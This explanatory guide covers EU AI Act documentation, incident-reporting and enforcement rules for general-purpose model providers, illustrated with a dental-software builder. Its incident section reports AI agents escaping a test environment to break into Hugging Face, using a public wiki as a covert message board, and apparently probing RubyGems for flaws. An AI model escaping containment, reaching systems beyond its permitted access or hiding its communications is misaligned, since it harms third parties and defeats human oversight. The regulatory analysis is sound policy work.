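Article 50 already applies, and the Omnibus left it largely unchanged, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* points out. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a chatbot's provider must inform people from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers must visibly label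 deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest. Patients can't learn from such a notice how reliable the dental firm's assistant is. The firm needs to know whether the model company already marks the model's text, because the firm is responsible for marking what its assistant writes.

The model's name, versions, release date and data origins appear in both the public summary and the Code's Form, and are the easiest facts to check. The Form refers companies to the training content template for its definitions of data sources, so the data source entries in the two documents should match.

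### The training content summary

Providers must use the three-section template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

In the general information section, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the amount of training data for each type of content as one of three ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Both models from the earlier examples were trained on 15 trillion tokens, so their providers would choose the same range as the provider of a model trained on 100 trillion. The provider also gives the date it last collected data.

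In the same section of the training content summary, the provider describes the languages in the data, focusing on the EU's official ones. The Form reserves this information for authorities, but the summary is public. The dental firm should therefore check the summary before asking the model company about Polish, although the template does not require the share of each language.

The section on data sources requires different amounts of detail for different sources, mainly to protect trade secrets:

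| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether such licences exist, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
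| Data scraped from the web | The crawlers and how they behave, the collection period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, including the provider's own unreleased ones |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 20 million domains would have to list two million, but the owner of a small website may still not find their site on the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about unlisted domains.

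The section on data processing covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and how it removed illegal content. AIAL found that the illegal content part of xAI's summary for Grok mentioned neither the removal of child sexual abuse material nor any other relevant measure.

A reader can learn little about a model's capabilities or risks from the public summary, mainly because legislators intended it to help people, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed". Two companies could train on the same sources and produce very different models, because much depends on the mix of data, the training methods and the computing power, and the template covers none of these in detail. It also has no field for test results or for some safeguards applied to the data itself. For example, a company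 that removed virology papers to make its model less useful for building weapons would have nowhere to report this, because the papers are legal.

The field on synthetic data is a partial exception. If a company distilled a small model from a much larger, unreleased one, the summary should show that the larger model exists. This is a sign that the small model may be more capable than its training compute suggests.

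Providers were slow to publish these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). In March, an AI Office official said the larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the summaries (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). By early August, AIAL had 39 summaries to assess.

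Blankvoort and colleagues also point out that the Commission gave readers no method for judging whether a summary is good enough. They propose 242 checks under six headings. One heading is consistency, both within a document and with related documents.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider that further trains a released model on data that changes the public summary must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A provider that removes a filter or connects the model to new tools without further training does not have to update the summary, even if the change makes the model much riskier.

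### What triggers a new Model Report

Updates to the Model Report depend on risk instead. Under Measure 7.6 of the Safety and Security Chapter, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- a condition that the signatory itself listed as one that would undo its judgement has come true;
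- the model's abilities, tendencies or resources have changed or will change, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- people use the model differently, or build it into different systems;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- better tests, or other developments, suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

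A model can need a new report even if its provider has not changed it, for example after an accident involving a competitor's similar model.

The deadline for an update depends on its cause. If the signatory itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before it releases the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time after it learns of the problem. It must give the new report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, with a list of what changed and why.

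Signatories must also send the Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. The Chapter lets a signatory skip the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and resources have not changed since the last one, if the model passes the "similarly safe or safer" test on every identified risk, or if the signatory will launch a more capable model in less than a month. The first exception will rarely help a company that keeps adjusting a hosted model. Measure 7.6 does not cover delayed launches, but a company whose launch has moved back by two months no longer qualifies for the third exception and should send the report.

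These exceptions remove only the duty to update the report every six months. A signatory must still update it if, for example, a near miss shows that an unchanged model is more dangerous than the signatory thought.

### How a change reaches the other documents

Under Measure 10.2, providers also commit to publishing summaries of Model Report updates, but only where publication is "necessary". The measure sets no deadline and does not require a version number or a list of changes. A provider could therefore meet every deadline for reporting to the AI Office while an old summary stays on its website for months. It is sensible to publish the new summary together with the changed model, with a date and a short list of changes.

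Signatories commit to updating the Model Documentation to reflect any relevant change in the information it contains, including for new versions of the same model (Oliver and Bommasani). The Form has spaces for a version number and the date of the last update.

The table follows five changes through the four documents.

| Change | Model Report | Public summary | Model Documentation | Training content summary |
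|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns to operate a computer from recordings of people at work | Update before release | New capabilities, risk results and mitigations | Intended uses, suitable systems, means of integration, any new data source | Add the recordings |
| The company trains it further on Polish text | Probably at the next six-monthly report | Probably no change | Version names; languages, for authorities | Languages and sources |
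| The company weakens a cyber filter | Update before release if the case for accepting the risk relied on the filter | New description of mitigations and results | No field | No change |
| Researchers publish a better test, on which the unchanged model hacks far better than before | Update within a reasonable time | New conclusion on cyber risk | No field | No change |
| A rival's similar model causes a serious incident | Update if the incident undermines the case for accepting the risk | Change if the conclusion changes | No field | No change |

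The last three changes concern safety most directly, but a builder with the latest copy of the Form might not learn of them. The model company should add its own note, because Article 53(1)(b) requires more than the Form does.

### A calendar for a model released on 1 March 2027

Suppose a company that has signed the whole Code puts its first model with systemic risk on the EU market on Monday, 1 March 2027.

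| Date | What is due | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | The company confirms its Framework | Two weeks before release, or four weeks after notifying the Commission if that is earlier |
| 22 February 2027 | The AI Office has the full Framework | Five business days after confirmation on 15 February |
| 1 March 2027 | The AI Office has the Model Report; the Model Documentation is complete; the training content summary is public | By release |
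| 22 March 2027 | The AI Office has the Model Report, if it accepted a delay | 15 business days after release |
| 24 March 2027 | The company answers a builder's request of 10 March | 14 days |
| 1 September 2027 | The AI Office has an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies; the company updates the training content summary if new data requires it | Six months |
| 1 March 2028 | The company reviews its Framework and whether it has followed it | 12 months after release, or sooner if there are grounds for concern |
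| 1 March 2037 | The company may start deleting old documentation | Ten years after release |

The Framework will usually be due before 15 February, because the company must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which it would normally do around the start of training. If it learns on 1 December 2026 that its model will cross the compute threshold, it must notify the Commission by 15 December and confirm the Framework by 12 January 2027.

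To get the extra three weeks for the Model Report, the company must file an interim report without delay, and the AI Office must believe the company is acting in good faith. The interim report includes the company's reasons for going ahead and any wider changes in systemic risk, but not the full test results. People could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the Office sees those results.

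The Chapter doesn't specify when the six months start. A company that delivers its report on 22 March might argue that the next one is due on 22 September, but 1 September is the safer date.

The Code sets no date for the public summary, so the calendar doesn't list one. A summary published on 1 March may be based on an unfinished Model Report, so the company should check the summary against the final report three weeks later.

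The ten-year rule covers earlier versions of the Model Documentation and detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations. The period runs from the model's release, so the company could replace a version in February 2037 and delete the old one a few weeks later. A separate rule requires the company to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the record, whichever is later. It would have to keep its records of an incident in June 2035 until at least June 2040.

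None of these rules requires a company to keep old public summaries online, so anyone who may need to prove what it once told the public should save a copy.

### Three ways the documents drift apart

Even a company that meets every deadline can end up with documents that disagree. Three cases seem especially likely.

The model company may replace the model behind a familiar name with a newer version without updating the documentation. The dental firm could detect this by running the same 300 patdients' messages, with personal details removed, through the assistant every week. Suppose the assistant used to misread the date in 12 of them and now misreads it in 27, because 20 answers have gone from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If the model hadn't changed, answers would be equally likely to flip in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in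 250 tests. A firm that tests weekly would still see such a split by chance about every five years, so it should repeat the test before complaining.

The firm should also rule out changes to its own instructions and tools. It can then compare the version names and last update date in the current documentation with those in its saved copy. If they match, it has good reason to ask the model company what changed.

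Samwald and colleagues treat versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, so one public summary may cover them all. If the model company switches off its biology filter for developers but keeps it in its own app, the summary will still list the filter, even though a firm that sells laboratories an assistant built on the developer version no longer has it.

That firm's customers might even be pleased, because the filter used to block about 2% of their ordinary requests by mistake. To check for a difference without sending anything dangerous, the firm could send 300 ordinary requests, with the usual mix of subjects, through both the app and the developer interface. If the filter were still running for developers, and its mistakes were independent, there would be only about a 0.2% chance (0.98³⁰⁰) that it would block none of them. If the app still blocks several while the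 developer interface blocks none, the safeguards probably differ. The company may instead have made the filter more accurate for developers first, so the firm should ask before concluding anything.

A reader without developer access has to rely on the wording. If a company sells a model in several forms, a statement such as "The model has a biology filter" is a warning sign, because it is unclear which forms have the filter.

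Suppose a company's Model Report contains the results from the earlier example, in which the model solved 62% of hacking tasks without safeguards and 4% with them. The company's launch announcement claims that the model "cannot carry out cyberattacks". The report does not support that claim, but only the AI Office and people inside the company can compare the two documents directly.

Outsiders can look for claims that are broader than any test could justify. A claim that a model "cannot" do something is suspicious because tests only measure how often it succeeds. A claim about all attacks is suspicious if the public summary describes only short tasks with no defenders. Outsiders can also look for reports that outside evaluators have published themselves.

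Readers can sometimes check a provider's claims against its other public documents. If a company advertises that it never trains on customers' conversations, anyone can see whether it ticked the box for user data in its training content summary.

A company's claim that its model is safe can also match the report and still mislead, because deciding what counts as "safe" is one of the value judgements that Martino Lena wants companies to record. The company may be accurately reporting its own conclusion, so a reader should check how it defines "safe" before looking for a contradiction.

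## How the documents are checked and enforced

Outsiders have no right to see a Model Report, even if they suspect that a launch announcement contradicts it. The AI Office should already have the report if the company signed the Safety and Security Chapter. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to demand further documents from any provider, test the model and punish a company that refuses to cooperate.

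### From a request to a fine

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Companies have to answer, and if one doesn't, the Commission can send a new request, after which the company risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that refusing a request is punishable on its own. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that the missing documents are inadequate.

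If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of their models.

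With this power the Commission can check a number in a Model Report without relying on the company that wrote it. If a report gives a model with safeguards a 4% success rate on hacking tasks, the Office can run such tasks itself. The Office is still working out how to do this well. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, presumably tests by people who work inside the company. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. But the companies may have granted that access voluntarily.

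Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A "structured dialogue" usually comes first. During this dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer its own measures, and the Commission can make them binding.

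On 11 September 2026 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". A company that hosts its model can comply by switching off access. A recall of downloadable weights would achieve much less, because other people already have copies. Either kind of recall would hurt builders. For example, the dental software firm's assistant would stop working until the firm found another model. Cornelißen advises builders to write their software so they can change models in the settings.

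The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 if it intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, ignores a request or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to the model, or fails to carry out a measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Provider | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
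|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| Medium | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| Large | €80 billion | €2.4 billion | €2.4 billion | 3% |

Among companies with a turnover below €500 million, smaller ones face a maximum fine that is a larger share of their revenue. For most other fines under the Act, the maximum for small companies is whichever figure is lower, but Article 101 as adopted in 2024 has no such rule. A start-up is still very unlikely to lose three-quarters of its revenue over one late document, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

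### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading, and included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests to Euractiv. On safety, the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, including how they physically protect their infrastructure. It also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

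The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training content summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

Virkkunen did not name any recipients. Some, but not all, developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission. In September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

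Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Citing the same report, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not verified this independently. The date of the requests is unclear, so they may belong to the August round or a later one.

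As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have announced any finding, order or fine based on these requests. It has not published the answers either, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 30 or more companies replied on time.

Most of the safety questions are about things a signatory should cover in its Model Report. The Office may have written to companies that had not sent a report, or it may have found the reports not detailed enough. If Euronews is right about OpenAI and Anthropic, even two companies that publish a lot had not given the regulator the information it needed. Unlike readers of a system card, the regulator could ask again.

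### The break-in at Hugging Face

The investigation of OpenAI concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes it as the most prominent of several safety incidents around that time. The public learned of it from OpenAI, which called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

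OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office. But according to Gao, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI could have published its post before it notified the Office, or the Office may have kept the report to itself, so members of parliament read about the incident online.

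Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives signatories five days, except in exceptional circumstances, to send an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Outsiders can't check whether a company met that deadline unless somebody discloses when the company learned of the breach and when it filed the report.

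Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public in September.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | OpenAI disclosed it | Yes |
| Agents used a German-language wiki as a message board, spring | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| Agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, May | Independent researchers disclosed it on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |

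The entry on RubyGems comes from Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which cites a Commission spokesperson. The researchers believe the agents were looking for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the claim and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, and Cornelißen write that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI on the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident, but the Commission's confirmation seems the better evidence. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the incident for weeks before the company spoke publicly.

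Companies have some freedom to decide which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hennis doubts that the wiki incident fits any of these. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to make reporting easier in doubtful cases. Herbosch concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

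A broader objection is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act therefore does not cover incidents during testing. The exemption is a weaker defence if the model was already on sale, or if a company's tests affect somebody else's real servers. The Commission's investigation may be the first to settle what the exemption covers.

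The three incidents show that even the best company publications can be incomplete. A system card written for a launch cannot describe an accident in a later test, and any updated Model Report goes to the AI Office. Company publications are good evidence of what the company admits, but the RubyGems incident suggests that they do not reliably show that nothing else happened. It became public four months later, through other people's work.

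### When a builder does not get its documents

The AI Office opened three channels for complaints in August 2026, and a downstream provider should choose the one meant for it.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Breaches of the model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | A model company will not explain its model's limitations |
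| Public complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches in areas that only the AI Office supervises | A model company's own chatbot does not reveal that it is a machine |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with AI providers | Confidential reports of possible breaches | An engineer knows that a Model Report leaves out a failed test |

The public tool rests on Article 85, while downstream providers have their own right to complain under Article 89(2). That article requires a complaint to give reasons and to contain at least:

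- the contact point of the model provider;
- the relevant facts, the provisions of the Act concerned, and why the downstream provider believes the model provider has breached them.

The firm can add anything else it considers relevant, including evidence it has gathered itself. The Act does not require it to contact the model company first, but a complaint without an earlier request will look weak. For the dental firm that asked about Polish dates, a complaint might read:

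> We build an assistant for dental patients on version 2.1 of this company's model. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act entitles us to documentation that gives us a good understanding of the model's limitations and enables us to meet our own duties. On 10 March 2027 we asked how accurately the model interprets dates in Polish, and how often it denies being a machine. We need the second answer to comply with Article 50. The company has signed the Transparency Chapter, which sets a 14-day limit for such answers. By 30 April it had sent only a link to its website, which covers neither point. We attach our request, the reply, the page as it stood that day, and a test in which the model misread the date in 27 of 300 messages. The company's contact details are below.

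The complaint relies on the Act and mentions the Code only in support. This matters because Article 89(2) covers infringements of the Act, and missing the Code's 14-day deadline does not automatically infringe the Act. The firm's own test also supports the complaint by showing that the limitation is real and that the company's website does not mention it.

Article 89(2) sets no deadline for the AI Office to reply to a complaint and does not oblige it to open an investigation or obtain the document. A firm with a launch in six weeks therefore has reason to keep testing the model itself and consider other suppliers. A firm that is still choosing a model may be unable to complain under Article 89(2). Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to documentation because it intends to integrate the model, but only downstream providers can complain, and the Act defines a downstream provider as one that integrates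 a model. If the model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the firm may have to wait until August 2027 for a valid claim.

Many small firms will worry more about damaging their relationship with the supplier. If a supplier ignores a specific question, such as one about Polish dental appointments, the Office can hardly ask why without revealing which firm asked it. The whistleblower tool offers confidentiality, but it is for individuals with inside knowledge, not dissatisfied customers. A trade association could collect similar complaints from several firms and report the common problem, though it might have to use the public tool because it does not build on the model itself.

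### Draft rules that cover AI systems

In October 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it will run enforcement proceedings. They do not cover model documentation. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), they implement Articles 75c and 75d, which the Digital Omnibus added for AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision. These include systems that companies build on their own models and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

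These rules would cover a case about whether ChatGPT tells its users that they are talking to a machine, but not one about whether OpenAI gave proper documentation to companies that build on the model inside ChatGPT. The second case concerns the duties of a model provider, and Article 101 calls for separate procedural rules for such cases.

Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation would see the evidence in the Commission's file only through outside advisers, to protect other companies' business secrets. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

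The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports the rules on access to evidence and time limits, but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Companies that build on a model and complain about it would benefit from similar protection in the rules for model providers.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission impose periodic penalty payments in cases about AI systems, so the amount a company owes grows while it delays. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, provides only for fines, so a model provider that delays its answers risks a large fine at the end but no daily charge.

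### What the public can get from regulators

A dispute about energy use raised doubts about whether the information in regulators' files is complete. The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models consume. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Code excuses providers who lack the data. He argued that this exemption contradicts the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

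The Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions and can make recommendations but cannot give orders. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She closed it in October. According to the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's objectives for that data, which does not bind the Commission.

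Lagodinsky has a good argument, because Annex XI accepts an estimate based on computing resources when a provider does not know the actual consumption. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took about 20 million chip-hours. At the H100 chip's maximum power of 0.7 kilowatts, that is about 14 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. A provider that knows its chip-hours can therefore give a rough figure without meter readings from its data centre.

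Even a complete answer would not have reached the public automatically, since the Form reserves the energy figures for authorities. But if the Code excuses a provider from recording a figure, the Commission cannot collect it, and researchers, journalists and others who later ask the Commission for it cannot get it either.

People in the EU have a general right to request documents that the Commission holds, so a researcher could ask for a Model Report. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, security or an investigation. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* describes a precedent from May 2026. Someone had asked for a risk report that the social network X prepared under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission refused, relying on a general presumption that such reports are confidential. The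 European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that this was maladministration because the Commission should have examined the particular report.

The same reasoning would require the Commission to look at a Model Report before refusing to release it, but the researcher might still receive little. X had already published a redacted version of its report, whereas the Code requires providers to publish a summary only under certain conditions. A Model Report is also more likely to contain details that would help an attacker. EU courts have accepted general presumptions of confidentiality for some investigation files, and the Ombudsman cannot overrule them.

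A narrow request seems more likely to succeed. It could ask for the date on which OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, or for a list of the models for which the AI Office has received Model Reports. Neither would reveal a trade secret or help anyone defeat a safeguard, though the Commission may still argue that releasing the date would interfere with its investigation.

### What the Commission can punish

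The chance of a fine depends mostly on whether the company broke a clear rule in the Act.

| Failure | Source of the rule | How easily the Commission could impose a fine |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, or a false answer, to a formal request | Articles 91 and 101 | Easily for silence; a false answer needs evidence |
| No training content summary | Article 53(1)(d) | Easily, because anyone can see that it is missing |
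| No documentation for builders | Article 53(1)(b) | Easily, once a builder complains |
| Documentation that covers every listed item but hides a serious weakness | Article 53(1)(b) | With more work, because "good understanding" is a matter of judgement |
| Late report of a serious incident | Article 55(1)(c) | With more work, because "serious" and "undue delay" are open to dispute |
| No answer to a builder within 14 days | Code, Measure 1.2 | Not for the delay alone, but it supports a case under Article 53 |
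| Thin or missing public summary | Code, Measure 10.2 | With great difficulty |
| Launch claim that contradicts the Model Report | No express rule in the Code | Not directly, but it could prompt a formal request |

To fine a signatory for a thin public summary, the Commission would first have to show that publication was "necessary", a point on which the two readings of Measure 10.2 differ. It would also have to show that the exemption for similarly safe or safer models did not apply, and that neither of the two permitted grounds for removing material did. It would then have to connect the failure to Article 55, which does not mention the public. Even then, a company that had sincerely followed the narrow reading could argue that it had not been negligent.

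The Commission has milder options. It can ask the company under Article 91 why it published so little, and a false reply would be punishable even if the thin summary was not. It can also decide that the company is no longer following the Code, and the company would then have to prove its compliance with Article 55 in another way. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, so a company that broke its promise to publish may get less credit in a case about something else. Any other pressure has to come from outside the Commission, for example from journalists and independent transparency scores, which have no legal effect.

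Companies that have not signed the Code face the same requests, evaluations and fines as those that have, and the Commission has more reason to question them because they must justify their own way of meeting each duty. But they are not bound by the promise to publish summaries that signatories make in the Code. Meta, for example, has not made that promise.

Signing the Code increases a company's legal exposure on this point, but only slightly, because the Commission would still struggle to fine a signatory for a poor summary. For most signatories, the lighter scrutiny that comes with signing probably far outweighs the added risk.
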